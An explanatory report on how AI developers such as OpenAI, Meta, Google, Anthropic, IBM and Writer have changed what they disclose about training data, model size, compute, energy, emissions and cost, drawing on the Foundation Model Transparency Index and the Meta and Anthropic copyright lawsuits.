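Wan and colleagues introduce these examples as a comparison on unchanged indicators, which slightly overstates how well the indicators match. The 2024 list has no indicators named "compute provider" or "open weights", and the closest ones covered who owned the hardware and who had full access to the model. This difference would matter in a comparison of scores, but it matters much less in a comparison of statements, because readers can see that one document names Microsoft Azure and the other doesn't name a provider.

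The researchers also found withdrawals that are not in the table. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. For Llama 2, Meta had described which kinds of behaviour it restricted, what instructions it gave to people who created training data, and the stages and objectives of training, but it did not do so to the required standard for Llama 4. Meta's 29-point fall is therefore at least partly a real loss of information, though nobody knows how many of the points are due to the new questions.

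OpenAI's description of how it enforces its usage policy also became much shorter. The GPT-4 system card described reviewers, classifiers and penalties. The passage that Wan and colleagues quote from the o3 card says only that the model can refuse to use its image generator if a request may break the rules. This is weaker evidence of declining disclosure than a missing number, because a company can move such a description to another public web page.

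One of these losses seems to extend beyond a few companies. In 2024, training objectives were the only upstream subject among the 20 highest-scoring indicators. In 2025, only about half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline from earlier editions. The indicators for both subjects have the same names in the old and new lists, but some of the decline may again come from the change in companies.

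The examples show that some companies stopped publishing particular facts, but not how common this was. Wan and colleagues selected them to illustrate withdrawals and didn't count how many facts companies withdrew or how many they published for the first time. Someone could count both from the published company reports.

Companies also made some new disclosures. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their measures against theft or unauthorised release of a model's weights. The two groups are not the same, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies made these disclosures because of the index.

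### What IBM and Writer did differently

IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history and ten points above the best score of 2024. The company gained points in all three groups of indicators: 12 upstream, six model and 13 downstream. It earned all 34 upstream points, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM was the only company to earn the point on six indicators.

Several of IBM's disclosures cover subjects that other companies publish almost nothing about. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, release code for training and running its model, and publish a risk test that outsiders could repeat. A company couldn't earn the points for these disclosures with a general statement of policy.

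IBM's flagship also changed. In 2024 the team scored a Granite model available only through IBM's own service, and in 2025 it scored Granite 3.3, which has open weights. The reverse happened at Mistral. Open weights are worth only one point, so they can't explain a 31-point gain by themselves, but a company that releases its model may also have fewer reasons to keep the details secret.

Writer rose from 56 to 72, and 11 of the 16 points it gained came from downstream questions. It earned six of the seven points for the model's impact and all five for usage data, though it may again have earned some of these for explaining which information it lacks. The change in questions therefore makes Writer's gain uncertain, as it does other companies' losses.

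Writer's upstream disclosures are easier to interpret. Writer and IBM were the only companies to earn every point for computing power in 2025. Writer published figures for Palmyra-X in 2024, including its chips, training time, energy use and carbon emissions, and published the same kind of information for Palmyra X5 in 2025. AI21 Labs published comparable figures for one model but not for the next.

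The researchers classify both companies, along with AI21 Labs and Amazon, as selling mainly to other businesses. These four averaged 68 points in 2025. Companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This can't be the whole explanation, since Amazon scored only 39.

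IBM and Writer improved their scores, which shows that not every developer became more secretive and that a developer could score well under the new rules. But few of the largest developers of consumer chatbots did the same, so these gains did little for people who wanted to know more about the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta's assistant.

### Fewer companies agreed to write reports

In 2024 the index team contacted 19 companies, and 14 (74%) agreed to write a report. In 2025 it contacted 23, and seven (30%) agreed. All seven had also taken part in 2024.

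As with the scores, part of this drop comes from a change in which companies were contacted. The 2025 team approached at least eight that were not on the 2024 list (Adobe, Alibaba, Apple, Baidu, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Nvidia and Zhipu AI), and none of them wrote a report. A fairer comparison uses only the 14 companies that both papers list as contacted. Of these, 11 wrote a report in 2024 and seven in 2025, a drop from 79% to 50%.

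The four that stopped were Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. Microsoft declined and Stability AI did not reply, so neither has a score for 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote the reports on Anthropic and Mistral themselves, though they say they can't tell whether Anthropic put more or less effort into the index than in 2024.

The drop in participation probably also lowered scores, since companies that write their own reports tend to earn more points. The average score of the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell only about two points, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025. The other two returning companies, Mistral and Anthropic, account for 42 of the net 55 points that all nine lost.

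Those 42 points should not be subtracted as measurement error, because when a company stops answering questions, outsiders have less information about its newest model, whether or not it has removed anything from its website. Mistral earned 15 upstream points in 2024, when it answered questions about how it had built its model, and none in 2025, when it did not. Some of the information it gave in 2024 may never have been public before the team asked for it.

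## Training data: company reports and court records

Company reports go back further than the index, and those of the largest developers show a marked change in what they publish about training data. In 2020 OpenAI published a table of the five datasets it had used for GPT-3, with the size and share of each. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the training data in one sentence, without naming any dataset or giving amounts. Meta made a similar change within five months. Anthropic never published a table of datasets for its Claude models.

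### OpenAI

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gave these figures for a training run of 300 billion tokens.

| Dataset | Times used | Share of training | Size (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

OpenAI drew more often on the datasets it considered better, so it trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Readers can check such figures against each other. OpenAI reported 2.9 passes through WebText2, but that dataset's 22% share of 300 billion training tokens would be about 3.5 passes, so at least one of the published numbers is slightly off.

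OpenAI had described WebText2 a few months earlier in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It consisted of 20.3 million documents, or 96 GB of text, from web pages whose links on Reddit had received at least three points of "karma", Reddit's measure of approval.

OpenAI did not explain where two of the datasets in the table, Books1 and Books2, came from. It called them "internet-based books corpora", although they made up 16% of the training mix. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) noted three years later that OpenAI had never released either dataset. When authors sued OpenAI in New York, its lawyers disclosed that the company had deleted both in 2022.

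OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset for GPT-4 and mentioned only "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other companies. The GPT-5 system card also lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, so users can see that OpenAI may train on their material. But OpenAI no longer publishes the names, sizes and shares of its datasets, and the GPT-5 description doesn't identify any website, publisher or product.

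### Meta

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) listed seven sources of training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. English-language Common Crawl supplied 67% of the training mix, and C4, a cleaned dataset also derived from Common Crawl, supplied 15%. Wikipedia, books and GitHub code supplied 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. The paper also gave the disk size of each source and explained how Meta cleaned it. For example, Meta kept only GitHub projects with one of three permissive licences and removed books that overlapped with another by more than 90%.

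Touvron and colleagues contrasted this with models that relied on data "either not publicly available or undocumented". They gave "Books – 2TB" and "Social media conversations" as examples of unhelpful labels.

Meta's description of its training data was the fullest disclosure by a large developer, but it allowed outsiders to reconstruct the dataset only approximately. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt that used the same seven sources and similar cleaning methods. Meta had not identified the five Common Crawl snapshots it used, only the years they came from. The researchers also set their own quality threshold for web pages, which left about as much text as Meta had used. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on another open dataset, found no information in Meta's account on language filtering for five of the seven sources.

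Five months after the first paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the data for Meta's next model as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It gave the total, two trillion tokens, but did not list the sources or how much of the data came from each. It also said that Meta had excluded data from its own products and had tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information.

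Meta had become less open about where its data came from, but the Llama 2 paper still reported 3.3 million hours of chip time, estimated carbon emissions at 539 tonnes and explained at length how Meta had trained the model to answer safely.

A year later, Meta again published some figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gave the data mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. It also said that Meta used a classifier to find subjects that the web covers too heavily, such as arts and entertainment, and reduced their share. These details help a researcher understand why the model is good at mathematics, but they don't show a novelist whether Meta used their books, because "general knowledge" could include almost any book or website.

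Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 listed publicly available data, licensed data and information from the company's products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. Meta had said that it used no data from its products to train Llama 2. The Llama 4 card contains far less detail than the 2023 table, but it records a change that directly affects Meta's users.

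### Google and Anthropic

Google disclosed less to begin with. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind, then a separate laboratory owned by Google's parent company, compared seven ways of weighting the training data for its Gopher model. The best gave 50% to MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own collection of web pages), 30% to books, and 10% each to news and C4. DeepMind used these proportions for 95% of Gopher's training and took the rest from Wikipedia and GitHub, but it did not identify the books or newspapers. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model similarly gave shares for six kinds of source. Half the data was social media conversations from sites the paper did not name.

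In *Gemini* (2023), Google wrote that its data came from "web documents, books, and code" and included images, audio and video. It did not disclose each source's share or the total amount of data. Google chose the mixture by experimenting on smaller models, as DeepMind had for Gopher, but this time it did not publish the results.

The Gemini paper contains evidence that the mixture of training data matters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a short text. Google briefly trained its largest Gemini model on extracts from websites that matched the test's training questions, and the score reached 96.0%, compared with a reported 87.8% without them. The test formats differed slightly, so the gain is approximate. But a small amount of well-chosen text can evidently change a result that customers use to compare models, and customers can't allow for that without knowing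 what the text was.

Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, data from users of Google products, material from Google's own workforce, and synthetic data generated by other models. The list covers more kinds of data than the 2023 sentence but still gives no names or amounts.

Anthropic has described the data for its Claude models in much the same way since 2023, as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages and other material. The Claude 4 system card (2025) lists non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic published slightly more before it had a product, naming filtered Common Crawl pages and "internet books" in a 2021 research paper as the main data for an experimental model.

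| Developer | Named sources or subsets, with shares | Kinds of content | Ways of obtaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (2020) | – | GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5 (2025) |
| Meta | LLaMA (2023) | Llama 3 (2024), with shares | Llama 2 (2023), Llama 4 (2025) |
| Google and DeepMind | Gopher (2021), PaLM (2022) | Gemini 1.0 (2023), no shares | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
| Anthropic | – | Research model (2021) | Claude models (since 2023) |

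All four companies now classify data mainly by whether they found it in public, paid for it, received it from users or made it themselves. These categories help readers answer some questions about privacy and licensing. But a category such as "publicly available" is so broad that a company can change most of its sources without changing the description.

Some developers of open-weight models are no more forthcoming. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models process parts of words, looked up the training data mixtures of six such models. It found the proportions for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Falcon, but not for Google's Gemma 2, Cohere's Aya Expanse or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Alibaba reported training Qwen 2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and using an earlier Qwen model to improve the balance between subjects, but did not report the balance itself.

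### Licensed, human, user and synthetic data

The tables for GPT-3 and LLaMA covered text that already existed on the internet. Developers now rely more on data they buy, commission, collect from customers or generate with other models. Little was ever public about these kinds of data, so the lack of detail is mostly not the result of developers disclosing less than before.

Wan and colleagues asked about each of them in the 2025 index, which has 12 indicators on how a company acquires data:

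- For licensed data, companies must name the sources and give details of what they paid. Developers have signed contracts with news publishers and online platforms, but the public knows little about the total cost or how much reaches individual writers. Only IBM named its sources.
- For new human work, companies must disclose the instructions they gave, where the workers live, how they are paid and what protections they have. Developers often hire these workers through specialist firms such as Turing and Mercor, so a model card that mentions "paid contractors" leaves out the employer as well as the conditions.
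- For usage data, such as conversations with a chatbot, companies must name the products it comes from and explain how they tell users.
- For synthetic data, companies must name the sources and state the main purpose of generating it.

Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not explain in their privacy policies whether and how they remove a user's data from training material when the user asks them to delete it. Anthropic did not make clear how such a request would affect models already in training or those it would train later. OpenAI described its policy well enough to earn the point for this question, but it earned almost no points for other questions about data.

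On average, companies earned 31% of the points for data acquisition. IBM earned all 12, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer seven. The other ten companies together earned 18 of a possible 120, or 15%. OpenAI earned one point, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none.

Companies scored even lower on the five indicators for data properties, which cover the size of the data, its languages, its subjects, whether any outside party has access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. The average score was 15%, the lowest for any of the main subjects in the index, and eight of the 13 companies earned no points. IBM earned half of all the points in this category. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for the size of their data.

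AI21 Labs earned nearly every point for disclosing where it gets its data (acquisition) but none for disclosing how much it has or what the data contains (data properties). These percentages show how little companies disclose now, but they are poor evidence of change because the 2025 edition reorganised the questions on data.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) says that developers used to reveal more about training data. It reports that leading developers had not yet published the summaries required by EU law, and that some offered only "a paragraph or two" in their other documents. Mozilla, which campaigns for a more open internet, supported the research.

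### Kadrey v. Meta

The datasets Meta named in 2023 included Books3. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the larger collection containing Books3, had reported that the books came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. According to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), Books3 held around 200,000 books from pirate sources, most published in the previous 20 years.

Anyone who read both papers could conclude that Meta had trained LLaMA on pirated books. The writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden drew that conclusion and cited both papers when they sued Meta in July 2023. Meta's unusually full disclosure helped the plaintiffs, and other developers almost certainly noticed the risk.

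Filings from the lawsuit that became public in January 2025 showed that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library that Meta's papers had not named. They also showed that some employees had worried about the downloads. Meta had asked the court to keep much of this material sealed. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, and wrote that the request seemed designed to avoid bad publicity rather than to protect business information from competitors.

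The writers' lawyers later said Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes through Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirate libraries. This is almost a thousand times the 85 GB of books in the LLaMA table. The figures aren't comparable, because the downloads could include scanned pages, duplicates and files that Meta never used, while the table covers text that Meta had selected for training.

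The LibGen filings also show that data described as "publicly available" may have been shared without the copyright owners' consent. Anyone with the right software can download a book from LibGen, so a developer could call the library publicly available. Meta had already used the phrase for a set of sources that included Books3. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same phrase or a similar one, and readers of their system cards can't tell how broadly each company interprets it.

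In June 2025 Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on its use of the writers' books for training, mainly because the writers had not produced enough evidence that this use harmed the market for their work. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had not named any source of books for Claude, so the public learned more from the lawsuit that Andrea Bartz and two other writers filed against it in 2024. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling describes how Anthropic built its library. The company downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies of books from LibGen later that year, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

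None of this was in Claude's model cards. Their categories of training data were broad enough to cover both pirated and purchased books, but a reader could not have guessed from them that Anthropic had acquired either on this scale.

Alsup ruled that training on books could be fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies for a permanent library was not. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says Anthropic would not have had this problem if it had paid for the books. Anthropic then settled the case for $1.5 billion.

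The settlement produced a list of about 480,000 books, which is more specific than anything in a developer's own documents. Writers can search it to see whether a title qualifies for payment. But the list covers only books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The millions of books Anthropic downloaded may include others that aren't listed, and the list doesn't show which books were in the training data for any particular version of Claude.

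### What the records leave out

Neither case made the complete training datasets public. The writers' lawyers and experts could examine confidential material, but court orders prevented them from sharing it. The published rulings include the names of libraries and the number of books, but not the share of books, web pages or code in the training data of any Llama or Claude model. Anthropic settled before a trial planned for December 2025, where more of the evidence might have become public.

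Because these writers sued over books, the court records contain little about users' conversations, contractors' work or synthetic data. The records also become public late. By the time the public learned in 2025 about downloads Anthropic had made in 2021 and 2022, the company had released several generations of Claude. Nor do the records show whether companies that have not faced the same scrutiny in court used similar sources.

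Researchers have tried to estimate the missing proportions from tokenizers, which some companies do publish. A tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of the joins therefore depends on what the sample contained. If pairs typical of computer code were joined early, the sample probably contained a lot of code.

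*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate the data mixture behind several tokenizers. For GPT-2, it estimated that 99.1% of the text was English, which fits OpenAI's account of filtering the dataset to leave only English. For GPT-3.5, it estimated that 62.6% was code. OpenAI described GPT-4o's data only in general terms. The paper's estimates for that model were 39% non-English text, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5, and 7.4% books.

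These figures describe the sample a company used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the data it used to train the model. Google reported that it built Gemini's tokenizer from a large sample of the whole training corpus, so the two should be similar. But OpenAI reused GPT-3.5's tokenizer for GPT-4, and Meta reused LLaMA's for Llama 2, even though it trained Llama 2 on a "new mix" of data. Llama 2's tokenizer therefore can't show what Meta changed in the training data when it stopped publishing its list of sources.

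## Model size, computing power, energy and cost

In 2023, OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the number of parameters in their largest models. Meta still published it for Llama 4 in 2025, and DeepSeek publishes even more information. Anthropic has never given a size for any Claude model.

A model's size is informative mainly in combination with the amount of training data. Together they let outsiders estimate roughly how much computing power the training took, and from that its cost, electricity use and carbon emissions.

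### OpenAI after GPT-3

A table in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that the model had 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and gave the width of each layer. It also covered seven smaller versions, down to one with 125 million parameters, and listed training settings such as the learning rate. An appendix gave the computing power used for training as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI said it had trained the models on Nvidia V100 chips in computers provided by Microsoft.

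Even in this paper, OpenAI didn't say how many chips it had used, how much electricity the training took or what the training cost. It gave an energy figure only for using the finished model, which needed about 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to write 100 pages.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave none of the main figures. OpenAI wrote that it would include no further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

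The GPT-4 technical report includes a chart showing how accurately OpenAI had predicted the model's performance on one measure, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so OpenAI disclosed that its prediction method worked but not how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 also omits the model's size and training compute. Two days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with a model card that gave its size as 117 billion parameters and its training compute as 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Anyone could have counted the parameters in the downloaded file, but OpenAI chose to disclose the chip-hours. The company evidently keeps such records and will publish them for some models, though not for its main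 commercial ones.

### Google's change in 2023

Google's April 2022 paper on PaLM in some ways disclosed more than the GPT-3 paper. It reported 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. Google used 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336 hours. The paper also gave the power each chip drew and the data centre's overhead, which together imply about 3,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. Google estimated the emissions at 271 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

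Thirteen months later, the PaLM 2 report withheld the model's size and architectural details. It said only that the largest version was much smaller than the largest PaLM but took more computing power to train. CNBC soon reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Google had not published these numbers, but they fit its description.

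Google's first Gemini report gave parameter counts only for the two small Nano models, which run on phones. The Gemini 2.5 report described the general type of architecture and said that Google had trained the models on several groups of 8,960 chips each, but not how many groups or for how long. Specialists can learn something about Google's engineering from this, but they can't calculate the computing power used in training.

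Google, like OpenAI, discloses more about its open models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that training its open-weight Gemma models emitted about 1,248 tonnes. Google has given no such figure for Gemini.

### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta published nearly everything about the computing behind Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its paper reported that the largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and up to 16,000 H100 chips. It also reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training. The model card listed 30.84 million chip hours for training this version.

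For Llama 4, Meta published only a model card and a blog post. The card lists the parameters, training tokens, chip hours and emissions of two models, Scout and Maverick, but not the total FLOP. It also omits the training of Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used to help train the other two and had not finished when it released them. The disclosed 7.38 million chip hours therefore understate the computing used for Llama 4.

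DeepSeek shows that a developer can publish such figures for a model that competes with the best American ones. In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, it disclosed 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens, a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 2.79 million chip hours. It broke the hours down into the main training run, an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and post-training. In 2025 the company added that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000. But DeepSeek gave no figures for energy or emissions.

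The table shows what each developer published in its main report or model card. A dash means the document has no figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Training emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | V100 chips, number not given | – |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | Up to 6,144 TPU v4 chips | 271 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | – | – | – | – |
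| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | Up to 16,000 H100 chips | 8,930 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800 chips | – |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (2025) | 109 billion and 400 billion | 40 trillion and 22 trillion | H100 chips, number not given | 1,999 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | – | – | TPU v5p chips, number not given | – |
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | – | – | – |

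### How many developers disclose these figures

In 2025, Wan and colleagues looked for nine facts about computing power, and the only one that most companies disclosed was the provider of their computers. Only IBM and Writer, which earned all nine points, disclosed the computing power, energy and water used for the final training run. DeepSeek earned four points, Meta and AI21 Labs two each, and Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI one each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

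Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their flagship model. The exceptions were Meta, IBM and Writer. Mistral disclosed no such figures for its flagship, but in July 2025 it published a study estimating that training and 18 months of use of an older model, Mistral Large 2, produced 20,400 tonnes of emissions.

Wan and colleagues also observe that the models thought to have taken the most computing power to train come from the most secretive developers. Totals based on published figures therefore leave out the largest training runs.

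Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers more models but fewer facts about each. It uses the research organisation Epoch AI's list of notable models, chosen because they advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had historical importance. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four had open-source training code. The two groups were about equal in 2020. The report doesn't give the share of models with published parameter counts or computing power, but says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

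Data on environmental disclosure cover a longer period. Luccioni and three co-authors, from Hugging Face, Salesforce, the consultancy Ekimetrics and Carnegie Mellon University, examined all 754 models on Epoch's list from 2010 to early 2025. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy or emissions, and as indirect if the developer released the weights or information about computing power, which outsiders could use to make an estimate.

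From 2010 to 2018, no developer on the list directly disclosed energy use or emissions, though 17% of models had an indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked at 10% of models released in 2022, then fell sharply. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models had neither direct nor indirect disclosure.

This is evidence that the public knows less about new models than about those of 2022, but much of the change may come from a shift in who makes them. Universities once produced many notable models, but in 2025 they produced one, compared with 87 from industry. Energy disclosure reached only 10% even in its best year, so most developers had no published energy figures to withdraw.

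Luccioni and colleagues also compared how much people used models with different levels of environmental disclosure, using token counts published by OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's 20 most popular models. Models with indirect disclosure handled 14%, and the one model with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, handled 2%. These shares don't describe the public as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers choose models differently from people who open the ChatGPT app.

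### Calculating computing power from size and data

Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute quite accurately if they know its size and the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. This makes six in total:

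computing power = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, the estimate is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion training tokens = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, within half a percent of OpenAI's published figure. For Llama 3.1, it is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta's figure.

Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, so the formula requires the number of active parameters. Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters and were trained on 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens respectively, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Using their total sizes, 109 billion and 400 billion parameters, would give 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 12 times as much. A single figure for a model's size can therefore be misleading unless the developer also describes the architecture.

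The formula covers one pass of training over the data. It leaves out failed runs and experiments, and it doesn't fit reinforcement learning well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score best, and writing them takes a lot of computing before any training on them begins. As developers spend more on this stage, outsiders will learn less from size and token counts than they did for GPT-3.

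### Calculating it from chip hours

When a developer publishes chip hours, outsiders can estimate the computation used by multiplying that total running time by the chips' maximum speed and by the utilisation, the share of that maximum the chips achieved in useful work. They have to guess the utilisation, which is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

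Meta reported using 7.38 million H100 hours, or about 26.6 billion seconds, to train Scout and Maverick. An H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second at a precision commonly used for training.

| Assumed utilisation | Computing power for Scout and Maverick (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

Doubling the assumed chip utilisation doubles the estimate of training compute, and plausible values vary by about a factor of two. Google reported 46% for PaLM and Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, while GPT-3's chips probably reached only about 20%. An error that large can determine whether a model appears to exceed a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

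Meta also published the number of tokens and active parameters, so readers can check the guess of 40% utilisation. Those figures give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 24%, so 40% would have been much too high. The chip hours also show that using total parameters instead of active ones would be a mistake, since the resulting 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is three times what the chips could have done at full speed. Readers can't make these checks when a company publishes only one of these figures.

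An H100 runs about twice as fast with lower-precision numbers, which Meta said it used for Behemoth. An outsider who doesn't know which precision a developer used could therefore be wrong about the chip's maximum speed as well as its utilisation.

### Estimates for closed models

Epoch AI uses both methods where it can. According to Stanford HAI, where it can't, it may compare the model's test results with those of models whose computing power it knows. This method assumes that developers get similar results from similar amounts of computing, but they often don't. Stanford HAI notes that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

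Estimates of the computing power used to train a closed model may depend on leaked figures, as they do for GPT-4. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of the chips' maximum speed. These figures imply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 65 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI has never confirmed them, so the estimate is reliable only if the leak was accurate.

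Executives' remarks can also reveal a model's size. Stanford HAI lists Grok 4 at three trillion parameters, the figure that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, mentioned at an investment conference in 2025. Such remarks lack the definitions and context that a technical report would supply.

Epoch can therefore still estimate the computing power used to train some closed models. It identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. But its counts omit models whose developers reveal too little for it to make an estimate. Epoch expresses the uncertainty in its estimates as 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

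Stanford HAI copied Epoch's data on 12 February 2026, so its copy has no estimates for the closed frontier models released later that year. The newest closed models named on its chart of computing power, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are from 2025. When the developer of a newer model publishes neither the number of training tokens nor the chip hours used, outsiders have to rely on leaks, the size of the developer's data centres or test results.

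### Energy and carbon emissions

Estimates of energy and emissions are based on computing power and further guesses. Multiplying chip hours by the chip's rated power gives an estimate of electricity use. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 MWh for Llama 4 Scout, exactly what five million chip hours would use at the H100's rated 700 watts. That calculation leaves out the electricity used for cooling and by the rest of the data centre.

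Calculating emissions from electricity use also requires knowing the source of the electricity. In 2024, AI21 Labs estimated that training used 570,000 to 760,000 kWh, but its estimate of training emissions ranged much more widely, from 2 to 300 tonnes. The company has since stopped publishing these figures.

Accounting methods can produce an even larger gap. Meta's model card for Llama 4 reports training emissions of 1,999 tonnes under the "location-based" method, which uses the mix of power stations on the local grid, and zero under the "market-based" method, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys. A company that published only the market-based figure would still be disclosing its emissions, but readers would learn almost nothing about how much power the training took.

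*Hugging Carbon* (2026) tested how accurate outside estimates are by estimating the training emissions of 292 models on Hugging Face whose developers had reported a total. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the reported figure, and 82% were within a factor of three. Estimates for closed frontier models are probably worse, because the paper could test its method only on models with some documentation. The reported figures also contain errors, and they are rare. Fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million models on the site have any environmental information.

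Separate estimates can agree closely when disclosure is good. A 2021 paper led by David Patterson of Google put GPT-3's training emissions at 552 tonnes, and Stanford HAI gives 588. Stanford HAI's estimate for Grok 4 is 72,816 tonnes, but the five digits don't mean it is precise.

Outside estimates can be badly wrong when developers withhold the necessary details. In 2019 Emma Strubell, one of Luccioni's co-authors, and two colleagues estimated that an automated search for a better model design at Google had emitted 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Journalists repeated this as the footprint of training any AI model, although the same paper gave about 12 kilograms for a small one. Patterson's paper later reported that Google's search had emitted only 3.2 tonnes, partly because Google had run it on a scaled-down model, which Strubell's team had not known.

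The "five cars" figure is now too low for the largest models. Meta's emissions estimate for the Llama 3 family is 11,390 tonnes, about 40 times the earlier figure.

### What models cost to build

IBM and Writer were the only companies in the 2025 index to disclose the cost of their flagship models. IBM estimated $10 million for its Granite model: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for experiments with training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. Writer reported a cost of $7 million to $8 million, most of it for computing.

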